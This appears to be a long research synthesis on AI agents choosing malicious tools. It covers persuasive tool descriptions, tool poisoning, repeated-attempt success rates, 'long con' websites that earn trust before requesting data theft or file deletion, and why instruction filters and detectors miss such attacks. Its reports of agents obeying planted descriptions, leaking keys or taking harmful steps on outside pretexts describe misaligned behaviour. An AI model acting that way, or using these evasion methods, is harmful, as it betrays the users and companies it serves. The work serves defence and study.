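Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A2M*, split the attack into two stages. The attacker first gets the tool called, then uses what the tool returns to steer the agent. For the first stage, a model drafts descriptions that make one of five kinds of claim:

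- Authority: the tool is official.
- Urgency: time is short.
- Comprehensiveness: the tool does the whole job in one go.
- Resource optimality: it is the most efficient choice.
- Security: it has certifications and protections that make it the safest choice.

The researchers kept the drafts that got the tool called. Across 95 tasks, the final description came from the comprehensiveness group in 31.6% of cases, resource optimality in 22.1%, authority in 18.9%, security in 14.7% and urgency in 12.6%. If the kind of claim made no difference, each group would supply about 20%. Comprehensiveness claims work by making the other tools look unnecessary. Li and colleagues caution that these shares don't show how well each kind of claim works by itself, but a defender who watches only for urgent language would probably miss most of these descriptions.

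Li and colleagues used GLM-4.6 for refinement, and on that model the agent called the malicious tool in 93.6% of tasks on average. The attacker achieved the full goal in 74.4%, averaged over three goals: stealing a secret key, changing the agent's configuration and making the task fail. When the researchers tried the same tools on four other models, the averages fell to 63.6% for calls and 24.5% for full success. GPT-5 called the tool in 65% to 76% of tasks but never gave up the key or changed the configuration. The attack made its task fail in 22% of cases.

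The call rate matters more for the sales agent, because the call itself delivers the report. But stealing a key requires the agent to search for a file it has no reason to open.

The studies also disagree about how much refinement adds to a first draft:

| Study | What counted as success | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spoofing the Toolbox* | Agent picks the malicious tool over a legitimate equivalent | 40% | 89% |
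| Mo and colleagues | Agent calls the malicious tool | 72–90% | 81–95% |
| Li and colleagues (A2M) | Agent calls the malicious tool | 39% | 94% |
| Li and colleagues (A2M) | Attacker achieves the full goal | 2% | 74% |

In Mo and colleagues' tests, a single prompt to a model already produced descriptions that worked most of the time, so refinement added only 4 to 12 percentage points. The legitimate tools in those tests may have been weaker competitors. When the Utah researchers ran the same attack against a legitimate tool with the same function, it succeeded in 43% to 73% of tests on Llama 3.3. A 95% success rate in one study can therefore come from a weaker attack than an 80% rate in another.

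### A separate figure for tool injection

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) reports a separate success rate for "tool injection", but uses the term to mean tool poisoning. The platform simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to refine each attack against a stand-in agent running GPT-5.1. The researchers selected successful attacks and ran them unchanged on eight combinations of model and agent software. A program then checked the simulated service to see, for example, whether a payment had gone through.

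Attacks using text in tool descriptions succeeded 21.1% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 63.8% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the lowest and highest rates, with both models running in the agent program OpenClaw. The software around the model also made some difference. These attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 50.1% of the time in OpenAI's own agent framework and 42.9% in OpenClaw. Almost all the agents refused when the researchers directly asked them to pursue the same harmful goals.

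Every attack in the set had already worked on the stand-in, so these rates measure how often a successful attack also works on another agent. An attacker's first idea presumably works less often. The rates also include tasks in which the user is the attacker.

### Trying again and again on a live agent

Suppose an attacker has a finished attack and keeps trying it on a live agent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

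1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the attacker has an 18% chance of getting through within 10 attempts, 64% within 50 and 87% within 100.

AI companies have begun to publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that Anthropic released with the model in February 2026. In a test of prompt injection in a graphical interface, with the model's extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

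If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, the attacker's success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The chance of all 200 attempts failing would be less than one in a quadrillion. This gap probably exists because attacks work far more often in some scenarios than in others. In an extreme case, an attack might always work in 18 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 82, so the success rate would be 18% after one attempt and after 200. The figures for Opus 4.6 fall between this extreme and full independence.

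The formula still works if one applies it to each scenario with that scenario's own p and averages the results. If the attacker doesn't learn from failures, this average is always lower than the result of using the average p for every scenario. This is because the attacker succeeds in the easy scenarios within the first few attempts, and the remaining attempts go to the hard ones.

An older model shows the same pattern at three points. The Decoder reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in AI security:

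| Attempts | Predicted from the single-attempt rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts but poor for a hundred. A defender who knows only the single-attempt rate can treat the prediction as a pessimistic estimate, but it could be too low if the attacker improves the attack between attempts.

The results may also rest on few scenarios. The rates of 78.6% and 57.1% for Opus 4.6 match 11 and 8 out of 14. If the test did cover only 14 scenarios, the attacker failed in three of them without safeguards, and one success more or less would move the rate by about seven percentage points.

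Later models do much better, at least with safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, 31.5% of individual attempts in a web browser succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The system card also gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which is more useful to anyone facing a persistent attacker.

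No browser attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On Gray Swan's general test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. If the formula held, the Opus 5 rate would rise to about 24% within 200 attempts. The Opus 4.5 results suggest that the real figure would be well below that.

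OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack them. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, tool responses and similar material had average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% against the three GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates can't be used to rank GPT-5.6 against Opus 5, because they are per attempt and the attacker differs from the one used on Opus 5. TechRepublic also notes that they don't give the probability of a breach in real use.

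### What prompt injection rates imply for malicious tools

The company figures above all measure prompt injection, but a malicious tool may contain no planted instructions. A model that usually resists planted instructions can still choose malicious tools. Planted text misled GPT-5 in only 13% of runs in Korgul and colleagues' tests, but in the Utah tests GPT-5 chose the malicious tool over the legitimate one more than 90% of the time.

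The tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the A2M results suggest the same thing: GPT-5 usually called the malicious tool and then refused to hand over the key. Resisting instructions helps an agent once a tool's description or output tells it to do something harmful. It helps much less when the agent must choose between two plausible descriptions and has no evidence that either tool is malicious. A low prompt injection rate is therefore good evidence that an agent will resist a formatter containing hidden orders, but little evidence that it will avoid a malicious formatter that only has an appealing description.

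The arithmetic of repeated attempts still applies, but here each attempt is a scheduled run that takes no effort from the attacker. Once someone has connected the formatter, every Monday run is another chance for the agent to call it. If each run had an independent 1% chance of ending in a call, the chance of at least one call in a year would be 41%.

In practice, the runs are far from independent. The description stays the same and the request hardly changes, so an agent that ignored the formatter this Monday will probably ignore it next Monday. The odds change if, for example, the company switches to a new model, someone rewords the request, or the agent comes to trust the tool after earlier calls.

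An attacker who doesn't care which company falls victim doesn't need to repeat the attempt. If 1,000 companies connect the formatter and 2% of their agents call it, the attacker can expect reports from 20 of them. This calculation uses only the average rate, so it holds even if the agents' decisions aren't independent.

### Fewer tries and less feedback

Real attackers face constraints that laboratories don't impose. They have to get the tool connected, and they may never find out why an attempt failed. A company would probably notice 200 attempts on its agent. Li and colleagues refined their A2M attacks separately for each task, so their attacker knew in advance what the user would ask. They acknowledge that refinement may work less well when the attacker sees little of the agent's activity or can run only a limited number of tests.

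If outsiders can reach a company's live agent only a few times, the attack success rate after one or ten attempts is a better guide to the company's risk than the rate after 200.

They matter much less for offline refinement, because the attacker makes the failed attempts on a stand-in. The Utah method took about four and a half minutes per task. A2M cost about $3 in model fees for each task and attack goal. In a separate A2M test, Li and colleagues refined descriptions on ten tasks and then tried them on 50 similar tasks not used in the refinement. The five models called the malicious tool in 74% to 90% of the new tasks. An attacker who can guess roughly what people will ask, as the formatter's maker can, doesn't need the exact request.

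The attacker's knowledge of the victim may matter more than the number of attempts. In Mo and colleagues' tests, when the attacker didn't know the agent's line of work or its tools, the success rate fell from 81% to 23% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 96% to 83% for Gemma 3. Weekly sales reports are so common that this lack of knowledge would rarely hinder the attacker who made the formatter.

A real attacker can also get some feedback. The operator of a remote server can see that an agent has listed the formatter but never called it, and can reword the description before the next Monday. The new wording has no effect if the host program keeps using the description that the user originally approved.

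## Why it is hard to judge whether a tool deserves trust

Before using the report formatter, the sales agent or the employee who connected it could consider whether it deserves trust. They could look at its description, what it returns, how many people use it and how it has behaved so far. The more easily an attacker can produce each kind of evidence, the less it should reassure them.

### Three beliefs

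Trusting a tool means relying on three beliefs:

- The tool does what it says. The formatter tidies the report's layout and leaves the figures alone.
- It does nothing else. The formatter doesn't keep a copy of the report or pass on the managers' addresses.
- Its publisher will keep it so. Next month's formatter will behave like this month's.

The sales agent can check the layout by comparing the returned text with the report it sent. It can't tell from the result whether the tool also copied the report, because copying leaves no trace there. No test today can show what the operator will do next month, and even an honest publisher might sell the tool or lose control of the account.

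A tool's description can also fail to match its code when no attacker is involved. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that 775 of 2,214 servers, or 35%, offered at least one tool with such a mismatch. One likely cause is carelessness. A common MCP development kit can build descriptions from programmers' comments, and if a programmer writes no comment, the tool has no description. If mismatches are this common among honest servers, a mismatch is only weak evidence of malice.

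### What a legitimate appearance is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose that 1% of the tools in a catalogue are malicious and that 95% of the honest ones look legitimate. Let m be the share of malicious tools that also look legitimate. Then the chance that a legitimate-looking tool is malicious is:

(0.01 × m) ÷ (0.01 × m + 0.99 × 0.95)

In a hypothetical catalogue of 10,000 tools, 100 are malicious, and 9,405 of the 9,900 honest ones look legitimate. If 20% of the malicious tools also look legitimate, 20 of the 9,425 legitimate-looking tools are malicious, or about 0.2%. If 95% do, 95 of the 9,500 are malicious, or 1%.

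| Malicious tools that look legitimate | Chance that a legitimate-looking tool is malicious | Chance that a suspicious-looking tool is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 95% | 1% | 1% |

In the bottom row, the chance stays at 1% after the buyer looks at the tool, whichever way the tool looks. The figures are invented, but any evidence helps only if honest tools produce it more often than malicious ones do. If attackers can easily copy a signal, it becomes less informative as more of them do so, approaching the case in the bottom row. Tool descriptions may already be that uninformative, since raters in the Utah study found refined malicious descriptions no more suspicious than honest ones.

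### Descriptions carry weight because of where they appear

An attacker can write a tool description in a few sentences and refine it for perhaps a few dollars, yet agents may give it considerable authority. *Same Payload, Different Channel* tested this on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. Five were "agent-native", meaning their makers advertise tool use as a main aim of training, and five were general-purpose. In each of 98 test cases, the researchers delivered a malicious instruction once in the user's message and once through a tool. The same tools were available both times, and an attack succeeded if the model made the call the attacker wanted.

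When the malicious instruction came in the user's message, agent-native models complied in 52.5% of cases and general-purpose models in 77.7%. When it came through a tool, both groups complied in about 41%. Both groups gave less weight to instructions from tools, but the difference was much smaller for agent-native models. No model made the harmful call when there was no malicious instruction.

The study also reports that instructions succeeded far more often in a tool's description than in its results. Against agent-native models, the success rates were 53.3% for descriptions and 6.7% for results. Against general-purpose models, they were 46.0% and 16.7%. The paper concludes that models treat descriptions as instructions and results as data.

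That comparison is less clean than it looks. The 50 description cases and the 24 result cases come from separate sets modelled on different earlier benchmarks, so the texts probably differ in how persuasive they are. The paper's figures make it possible to work out how the same texts did in the user's message:

| | Cases written for descriptions | Cases written for results |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-native, through the tool | 53% | 7% |
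| Agent-native, in the user's message | 60% | 26% |
| General-purpose, through the tool | 46% | 17% |
| General-purpose, in the user's message | 90% | 43% |

The texts written for results were weaker everywhere, which explains part of the gap. Location still seems to matter a great deal for agent-native models, since instructions kept nearly nine-tenths of their effect in a description but only about a quarter in a result. The difference is modest for general-purpose models, where instructions kept about half of their effect in a description and two-fifths in a result. The tests left out closed models such as Claude and GPT-5, which may behave differently.

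The place where a text appears doesn't show who wrote it. Just by publishing a tool, anyone can write in the place that agent-native models seem to treat most like a source of instructions.

### Results the agent cannot check

The sales agent has the original report, so it can check the formatter's output. More often, agents call a tool because they don't know the answer, and then they have nothing to compare the result with.

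Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, placed software between agents and their tools to alter the results the tools returned. In one set of tests, five agents used ten retrieved passages to judge whether factual claims were true. They were wrong 7.9% of the time without interference, 40.2% when one passage was false, and 57.9% when five were false. These rates exclude runs in which the agent declined to give a verdict. Qwen2.5 raised the average for a single false passage, with an error rate of 71% compared with 29% to 37% for the other four.

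False passages misled the agents most often when written in the neutral style of a news agency, succeeding 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a scholarly style full of citations and 36.9% for rumour. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to distrust obvious persuasion but not calm statements of fact. Agents also rejected 14.5% of true claims worded cautiously and 6.8% of those worded confidently. These percentages are consistent with only about ten and five errors, so the difference is weak evidence that caution makes an honest source less credible.

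Newer models did better but were still far from safe. When five of the ten passages were false, their error rates averaged 42.5%, compared with 58.4% for the older group, and ranged from 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4% for DeepSeek V3.2.

Tool results can also steer an agent's next move. Zhan and colleagues planted fake papers in a real citation network so that an agent following references would go in a circle. The newer models entered these loops in 72.7% of runs on average. The paper calls this essentially unchanged compared with older models, which holds only if Llama 3 is excluded, because it hardly used its tools and so rarely met a trap. With Llama 3 included, the older average was 59.1%. A model's resistance to false statements did not predict whether it would avoid the loops. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to mislead with false passages, but it entered 58% of the loops.

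Other experiments suggest that agents defer to tools even when they have grounds for doubt. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models access to a web search tool, a code runner and a second AI model, and corrupted the results these tools returned. On average, the models adopted the corrupted result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. They often adopted false results on questions they answered correctly without tools. Some models questioned a result in their written reasoning, or even stated the right answer there. Prompts telling the models to verify results made them adopt fewer corrupted results from all three tools, and did little harm when the results were correct.

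More capable agents may not be better at judging tools. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents could consult a specialised model that classifies items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. They copied its answers wholesale, and stronger agents did so more completely, passing up better answers they could have reached alone. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents given persistently misleading tool results could do worse than matched agents given no information from their tools.

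Unless the agent can check a result independently, the result's plausibility is not good evidence that the tool works. Even a thorough check of the result cannot show whether the tool also copied data.

### Popularity

If thousands of people use a formatter, somebody would probably have complained about broken layouts or wrong totals. Popularity is therefore reasonable evidence that a tool does what it says, provided the users are real. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) linked 18,617 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to campaigns of fake endorsements.

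Even real users provide little evidence that the tool does nothing else. They see the same returned text as the sales agent, so a thousand of them can all miss the same copying. More users help only if a few of them check something else, such as the tool's code or network traffic.

### A good record can be part of the attack

A tool's track record looks like better evidence, because an attacker has to build it by making the tool behave well. The strength of this evidence depends on whether a malicious tool would have been detected by now.

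Suppose again that 1% of tools are malicious, and that a malicious formatter visibly misbehaves in one run out of ten. It has a 12% chance of showing no misbehavior on 20 Mondays in a row (0.9^20). A harmless formatter never misbehaves, so after 20 clean Mondays the chance that a given formatter is malicious falls from 1% to about 0.12%. Now suppose a malicious formatter changes nothing until the annual report. Its runs on 20 ordinary Mondays look the same as a harmless formatter's, so the chance stays at 1%. The same is true if it secretly copies every report, because none of its runs looks wrong.

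For *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted tasks from five existing collections of agent tests to make 1,970 episodes. In each one, an agent probes an unfamiliar tool three times, then proposes a final call. The agent asks for an ordinary response, checks that identifiers and checksums agree, and tries the tool in an isolated environment. In the harmful episodes, the tool does damage only if the final call meets a hidden condition, such as exporting data with cross-checking switched off. Each harmful episode has a safe counterpart with the same task and interface.

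The researchers measured how well various checkers could decide whether to allow the final call, but not how often agents fall for such tools.

| Checker | Harmful calls accepted | Safe calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Three existing safeguards (ToolShield, GuardAgent and a language model as judge) | 100% | 0% |
| Keyword rules | 93.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4, reading the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
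| Simple word-based classifier, trained on such episodes | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| VISTA-Guard, the researchers' own detector, best version | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The three safeguards approved everything. GPT-5.4 rejected most calls, accepting 22.2% of the harmful ones and 19.6% of the safe ones. Its approval is therefore no evidence that a call is safe, and by Bayes' rule it even slightly raises the probability of harm. VISTA-Guard, a language model trained on episodes of this kind, does much better. Its input is a structured summary that counts the warnings and mismatches in the probes and lists the settings of the final call. If 1% of calls were harmful, its approval would cut the chance of harm to about 0.04%, but about five in six of the calls it blocked would be safe.

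VISTA-Guard relies on clues in the tool's behaviour. In an example from the paper, both consistency checks had already reported a mismatch before the harmful call. A more careful attacker would return clean results to every probe, leaving only the final call's settings as evidence. A detector that Yan and colleagues trained on those settings alone rejected 89% of safe calls. They acknowledge that their tests used a fixed number of probes and no attackers who adapt to the defence. The test's design may also partly explain why the existing safeguards performed poorly, since ToolShield accepted only 8.3% of harmful calls on a second set of episodes drawn from other collections.

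*Trust No Tool* shows how hard it is to interpret a track record correctly, and *The Long Con on the Web* measured how a good one affects the agent. In the second study, the attacker controls only a website. The site first gives a coding agent five correct pieces of help with its task, each of which the agent can confirm on its own system. It then asks for a harmful step, such as sending out data or deleting files, and presents it as part of a compliance process. The researchers built 56 simulated company settings, and in all of them the agent could finish the job without the harmful step. The attack counted as successful in a setting if the server recorded the harmful change in either of two attempts.

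The attack succeeded in 48 of the 56 settings against OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, in 38 against ZCode running GLM-5.3-Flash and in 34 against QwenCode running Qwen3.7-Plus. The researchers then varied the amount of help that came first, and did the same for two earlier methods of planting instructions in web pages:

| Attack | Codex, no prior help | Codex, five helps | ZCode, no prior help | ZCode, five helps |
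|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long con | 25.0% | 85.7% | 37.5% | 67.9% |
| Instructions adapted to the page | 23.2% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 55.4% |
| Instructions refined by trial and error | 14.3% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 51.8% |

Prior help raised the success rate of every attack on both agents, but it wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers kept the five instances of help but removed the appeals to company policy, the success rate against Codex fell to 12.5%, lower than the full attack achieved with no help. Help seems to make an agent readier to accept a good pretext, but the attacker still has to supply one. The researchers describe the effect as trust-like behaviour and don't claim to know what happens inside the models.

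An attacker can provide genuine help fairly easily. The researchers put harmless versions of their help pages on the public web, and ZCode found the right page through an ordinary search in 46 of the 56 tasks and used it in 43. An attacker has to write accurate guides and rank well in search results, but doesn't need access to the company.

The website may give good advice, but it has no authority over what the company deletes or whom it emails. The researchers based their defence on this point. Before a sensitive step, the agent must confirm that the request comes from the user or a company rule, that the task cannot be done safely without that step, and that whoever asked has permission. With these instructions, no attack succeeded against Codex or ZCode, and both completed every task. However, the researchers did not redesign the attack to get around the defence, and every task they tested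 had a safe alternative, which real tasks sometimes lack.

In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) put a harmless request, such as a simple arithmetic problem, ahead of a malicious one in the text that an agent reads. This raised the average success rate of the attack across four older models from 41.9% to 76.4%. They call it a foot-in-the-door attack, after the finding in psychology that people who grant a small favour are more likely to grant a larger one. The arithmetic had nothing to do with the user's task, so the attacker had not earned trust by being useful. They suggest that an agent rarely reconsiders a request once the request is part of its plan.

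### Limits on inspecting the code

If appearances, results and records can all mislead, a careful buyer might ask to read the formatter's code. That would help, but computer scientists have known for decades that reading a program's code can't fully establish whether it deserves trust.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made the classic argument in a lecture on accepting the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. As Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained, programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the form that a computer runs. Thompson altered a compiler in three steps:

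1. When the compiler translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. When it translates a new copy of itself, it adds both of these alterations to the copy.
3. Thompson then deletes the alterations from the compiler's source code. The running compiler puts them back every time someone rebuilds it.

Anyone who reads the source code of the password program or the compiler now finds nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023) ran the original, which Thompson had kept and which consists of only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. Another group of Unix programmers had once copied the altered compiler and noticed a problem only because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

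A user who suspects a compiler can now check it for hidden alterations by translating its source code with a second, independent compiler, then using both the result and the suspect compiler to translate the same source again. If the two outputs match exactly, either both are clean or both contain the same hidden alteration. The latter is very unlikely if different people made the two compilers. The method requires the source code, a second compiler and a build process that always gives the same output from the same input. The buyer of a formatter that runs on a remote server has none of these. Even if the operator publishes the source code, the buyer can't see whether the server is running it.

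Even someone who has the exact code faces a second limit. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) showed that no program can identify every virus without mistakes. If a perfect detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other files only if the detector classifies it as clean. The detector's answer about this program would always be wrong.

Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives a version of the proof that carries over easily to tools. For any calculation, one can build a report formatter that runs the calculation first and copies the report only if the calculation finishes. A program that could always determine whether such a formatter copies reports could also determine whether any calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that in every case. The same argument applies to nearly any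 program behaviour a buyer might care about.

*Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, a survey by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, reports that the result also covers hidden triggers, so no method can find every tool that behaves well until some condition is met. But the result rules out only perfect detectors. The analysis program MineSweeper found the hidden trigger in every piece of real malware it was tested on, taking 2 to 28 minutes for each. Evans also warns against overstating the theorem, since a checker that is right nearly all the time is still possible and useful.

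For the formatter, the theorem may matter less than the fact that reading a tool's code doesn't show whether the user agreed to what it does. Code that sends a copy of the report to another server could be stealing it or making a backup the customer asked for. Evans makes the same point about a program that replaces advertisements on web pages, which could be malware or an ad blocker.

### Relying on software that nobody inspects

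People might object that this standard is too strict, because hardly anyone inspects the software on their own computer and most of it works well enough. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* points out that programmers routinely download and run strangers' code that almost no one checks, yet there are far fewer problems than one would expect.

When people decide whether to trust software, they rely more on institutions than on inspection. A company that buys accounting software knows the seller's name, signs a contract and can sue. The seller has other customers and a reputation, and would lose more by stealing data than it could gain. These are better signals than a tidy description because they are harder for a fraudster to fake. In the abstract of his lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote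 the software. He ends the lecture by arguing that society should condemn breaking into a computer as strongly as breaking into a neighbour's house.

A sales agent that picks up a formatting tool mid-run may have none of this support. The publisher might be an account opened last week, with no contract or address. The agent chooses in seconds, and it can't ask a colleague who has used the tool unless somebody has given it a way to.

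The objection does show that a tool can deserve trust without anyone having read its code. If the company's purchasing staff chose a formatter from a supplier they can hold to account, the agent can reasonably rely on their judgement. But contracts can't be the whole explanation, because programmers download code from strangers who have usually signed nothing, and nobody has fully explained why that so rarely goes wrong. It would be risky to assume that agents will be as lucky, because attackers can study them and rehearse attacks in private. Liability also works only after someone has noticed the harm. If a formatter secretly copies every report but returns a perfect layout, the company has no reason to look for anyone to sue.

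## Why filtering bad instructions is insufficient

To protect its sales agent from a malicious formatter, the company could screen every tool description with an instruction filter before the agent reads it. An instruction filter is any check that removes or blocks instruction-like or manipulative text. Filters stop many attacks, but there is little for them to detect here because the formatter's description contains no hostile instructions and reads much like one an honest maker would write.

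### How instruction filters work

The simplest filter is a pattern scanner, which checks text for a list of warning signs, such as demands to ignore earlier instructions, hidden characters or markup that makes a passage look urgent. It is fast and gives the same answer for the same text, but it misses any attack that doesn't match the list.

A trained detector is usually a small model that has learned from examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each new text, and the host program blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Some developers instead ask a general-purpose model whether a text looks malicious.

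Other defences leave the text in place and change how the agent's own model treats it. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, so that the user's request outranks anything in a web page or email. StruQ splits the model's input into a trusted part and a data part, and trains the model to follow only instructions in the trusted part. SecAlign, a related method, trains the model to prefer responses that follow the real instruction over those that follow a planted one.

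Developers can also warn the model in its prompt. Google (2026), in its security guidance for agents that use WebMCP, recommends "spotlighting", which means marking untrusted text and telling the model to treat it as data. Putting the text between special markers adds little length but fails if an attacker guesses the markers. Encoding the text is more robust but makes it about a third longer. The guidance also recommends running a detector on tool descriptions before the agent uses any tool, and on each result afterwards.

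Ranking instructions by source is hard to apply to tool descriptions. Anthropic's interface, for example, puts them in the system prompt, so a model that prioritizes the system prompt may also prioritize a description written by a stranger.

### The argument against relying on filters

The argument has four premises:

1. Filters look for text that gives orders or departs from the user's task.
2. A persuasive tool description makes factual claims, in the place where such claims belong.
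3. Honest tools make the same claims, so the wording doesn't separate honest tools from dishonest ones.
4. Whether a claim is true depends on the tool's code and its operator's conduct, which lie outside the text.

If all four claims are true, a filter that reads only the description can't tell an honest formatter from a malicious one, however well trained it is. There is a reasonable objection to each claim.

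### Filters look for orders

*MCP-ITP* gives a detector model a prompt that shows what filters typically look for. The model is told to find "suspicious instructions that deviate from the original function of the tool". The listed warning signs include attempts to override earlier instructions, text in strange formats, and demands that the agent use one tool instead of another. A plain description of a formatter has none of these signs. If the model is unsure, it is told to answer that the tool is harmless.

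Developers built filters to look for overt orders because such orders work. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) added poisoned tools to 45 real MCP servers and tested 20 model settings. Each poisoned tool's description ordered the agent to misuse one of the server's legitimate tools, for example to read a private key or to send an email to a different address. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% against o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases.

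Wang and colleagues propose stripping suspicious commands from tool descriptions. This would stop many real attacks. *Spoofing the Toolbox* reports that existing MCP detectors caught every malicious description that used a tag to draw the agent's attention.

Good detectors also catch most instructions hidden in tool results. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text. The best, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% to 88% of the planted instructions on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking and travel tasks, and all of those on a second benchmark that simulates customer service. Liu used only fixed attacks and regards these rates as upper limits, since an attacker who studied a detector could evade it more often.

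A detector's high score on one benchmark can be misleading. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark made of emails, tables and programming questions, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its makers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Liu concludes that detectors work on text similar in form to their training examples. A company choosing a filter for tool descriptions should therefore test it on tool descriptions, which Liu's experiments did not cover.

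Filters stop crude attacks, but attackers can drop the crude phrases and still succeed almost as often. Wang and colleagues added two classic attack phrases, the kind a pattern scanner finds most easily, to their poisoned descriptions, and the average success rate rose by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points.

*MCPTox* also suggests that ignoring orders isn't enough. In 18.9% of the failed attacks it analysed, the agent called the poisoned tool itself. The paper counted these as failures because the attacks were meant to do harm through a legitimate tool. For the formatter's maker, that call would be a success, because it delivers the report.

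### Persuasive descriptions make factual claims

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of filter against their attack, ToolHijacker, in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026. The attack uses a persuasive tool description with two parts. One part resembles the requests that users are likely to make, so that the search component returns the tool, and the other persuades the model to choose it. The attacker refines both parts on a stand-in system, without querying the victim's.

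Against GPT-4o, the best version of ToolHijacker succeeded 96.7% of the time on the MetaTool collection and 88.2% on ToolBench, which has thousands of tools. A description that simply ordered the model to select the malicious tool succeeded 6.0% and 24.8% of the time, according to conference slides by Shi and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because the search component seldom returns such a tool. But in a test on one task, the search component returned the malicious tool every time even without the persuasive part of its description, and GPT-4o then chose it only 5% of the time, compared with 99% for the full description.

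Shi and colleagues first tried models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. ToolHijacker still succeeded 90.8% to 99.6% of the time against StruQ and 84.6% to 97.5% against SecAlign. They then tried four detectors:

- Known-answer detection gives a model a small task, such as repeating a phrase, and then shows it the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the phrase, the text has probably diverted it.
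- DataSentinel works the same way, but its makers trained the model specially for the test.
- Perplexity detection measures how improbable the wording is to a language model, which helps to expose garbled text.
- Windowed perplexity detection does this for short stretches of the text, so that a garbled phrase stands out.

The table shows the share of malicious descriptions that each detector missed. One version of the attack used a model to rewrite whole sentences, while the other used an algorithm to change individual words, which can make the text less readable.

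| Detector | Missed when a model rewrote sentences | Missed when an algorithm changed words |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | 100% | 90% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 80–90% |
| Windowed perplexity | 100% | 50–80% |

Each figure is based on ten malicious descriptions per collection, so a difference of ten percentage points amounts to one description. The detectors still clearly failed overall, and none caught any of the naturally worded descriptions.

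Shi and colleagues explain that their tool descriptions contain no instructions unrelated to the task. Known-answer detection works by checking whether a text has diverted the model to another task, and a description that only promotes its own tool doesn't divert it.

The example of a finished description in the ToolHijacker conference slides is an outright instruction to prefer the malicious tool for every request. ToolHijacker is therefore weak evidence about descriptions that make only factual claims, but it reveals a different gap in the defences. When the model's task is to choose a tool, an order to choose a particular one doesn't look like a departure from the task.

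Jia and colleagues provide more direct evidence about plausible claims. They ran several prompt injection detectors and MCPScan, a scanner built for MCP, on 200 malicious and 200 harmless tool descriptions. The detectors flagged few harmless descriptions but missed most of the malicious ones. Jia and colleagues attribute the misses to the use of plausible descriptions instead of explicit instructions.

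### Newer models resist orders better

This might matter less if agents no longer obeyed planted text, and models have become much better at resisting it since 2025. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 in 252 tool-use scenarios, and none carried out the planted instruction. Later models, such as Claude Opus 5, have also done well in company tests.

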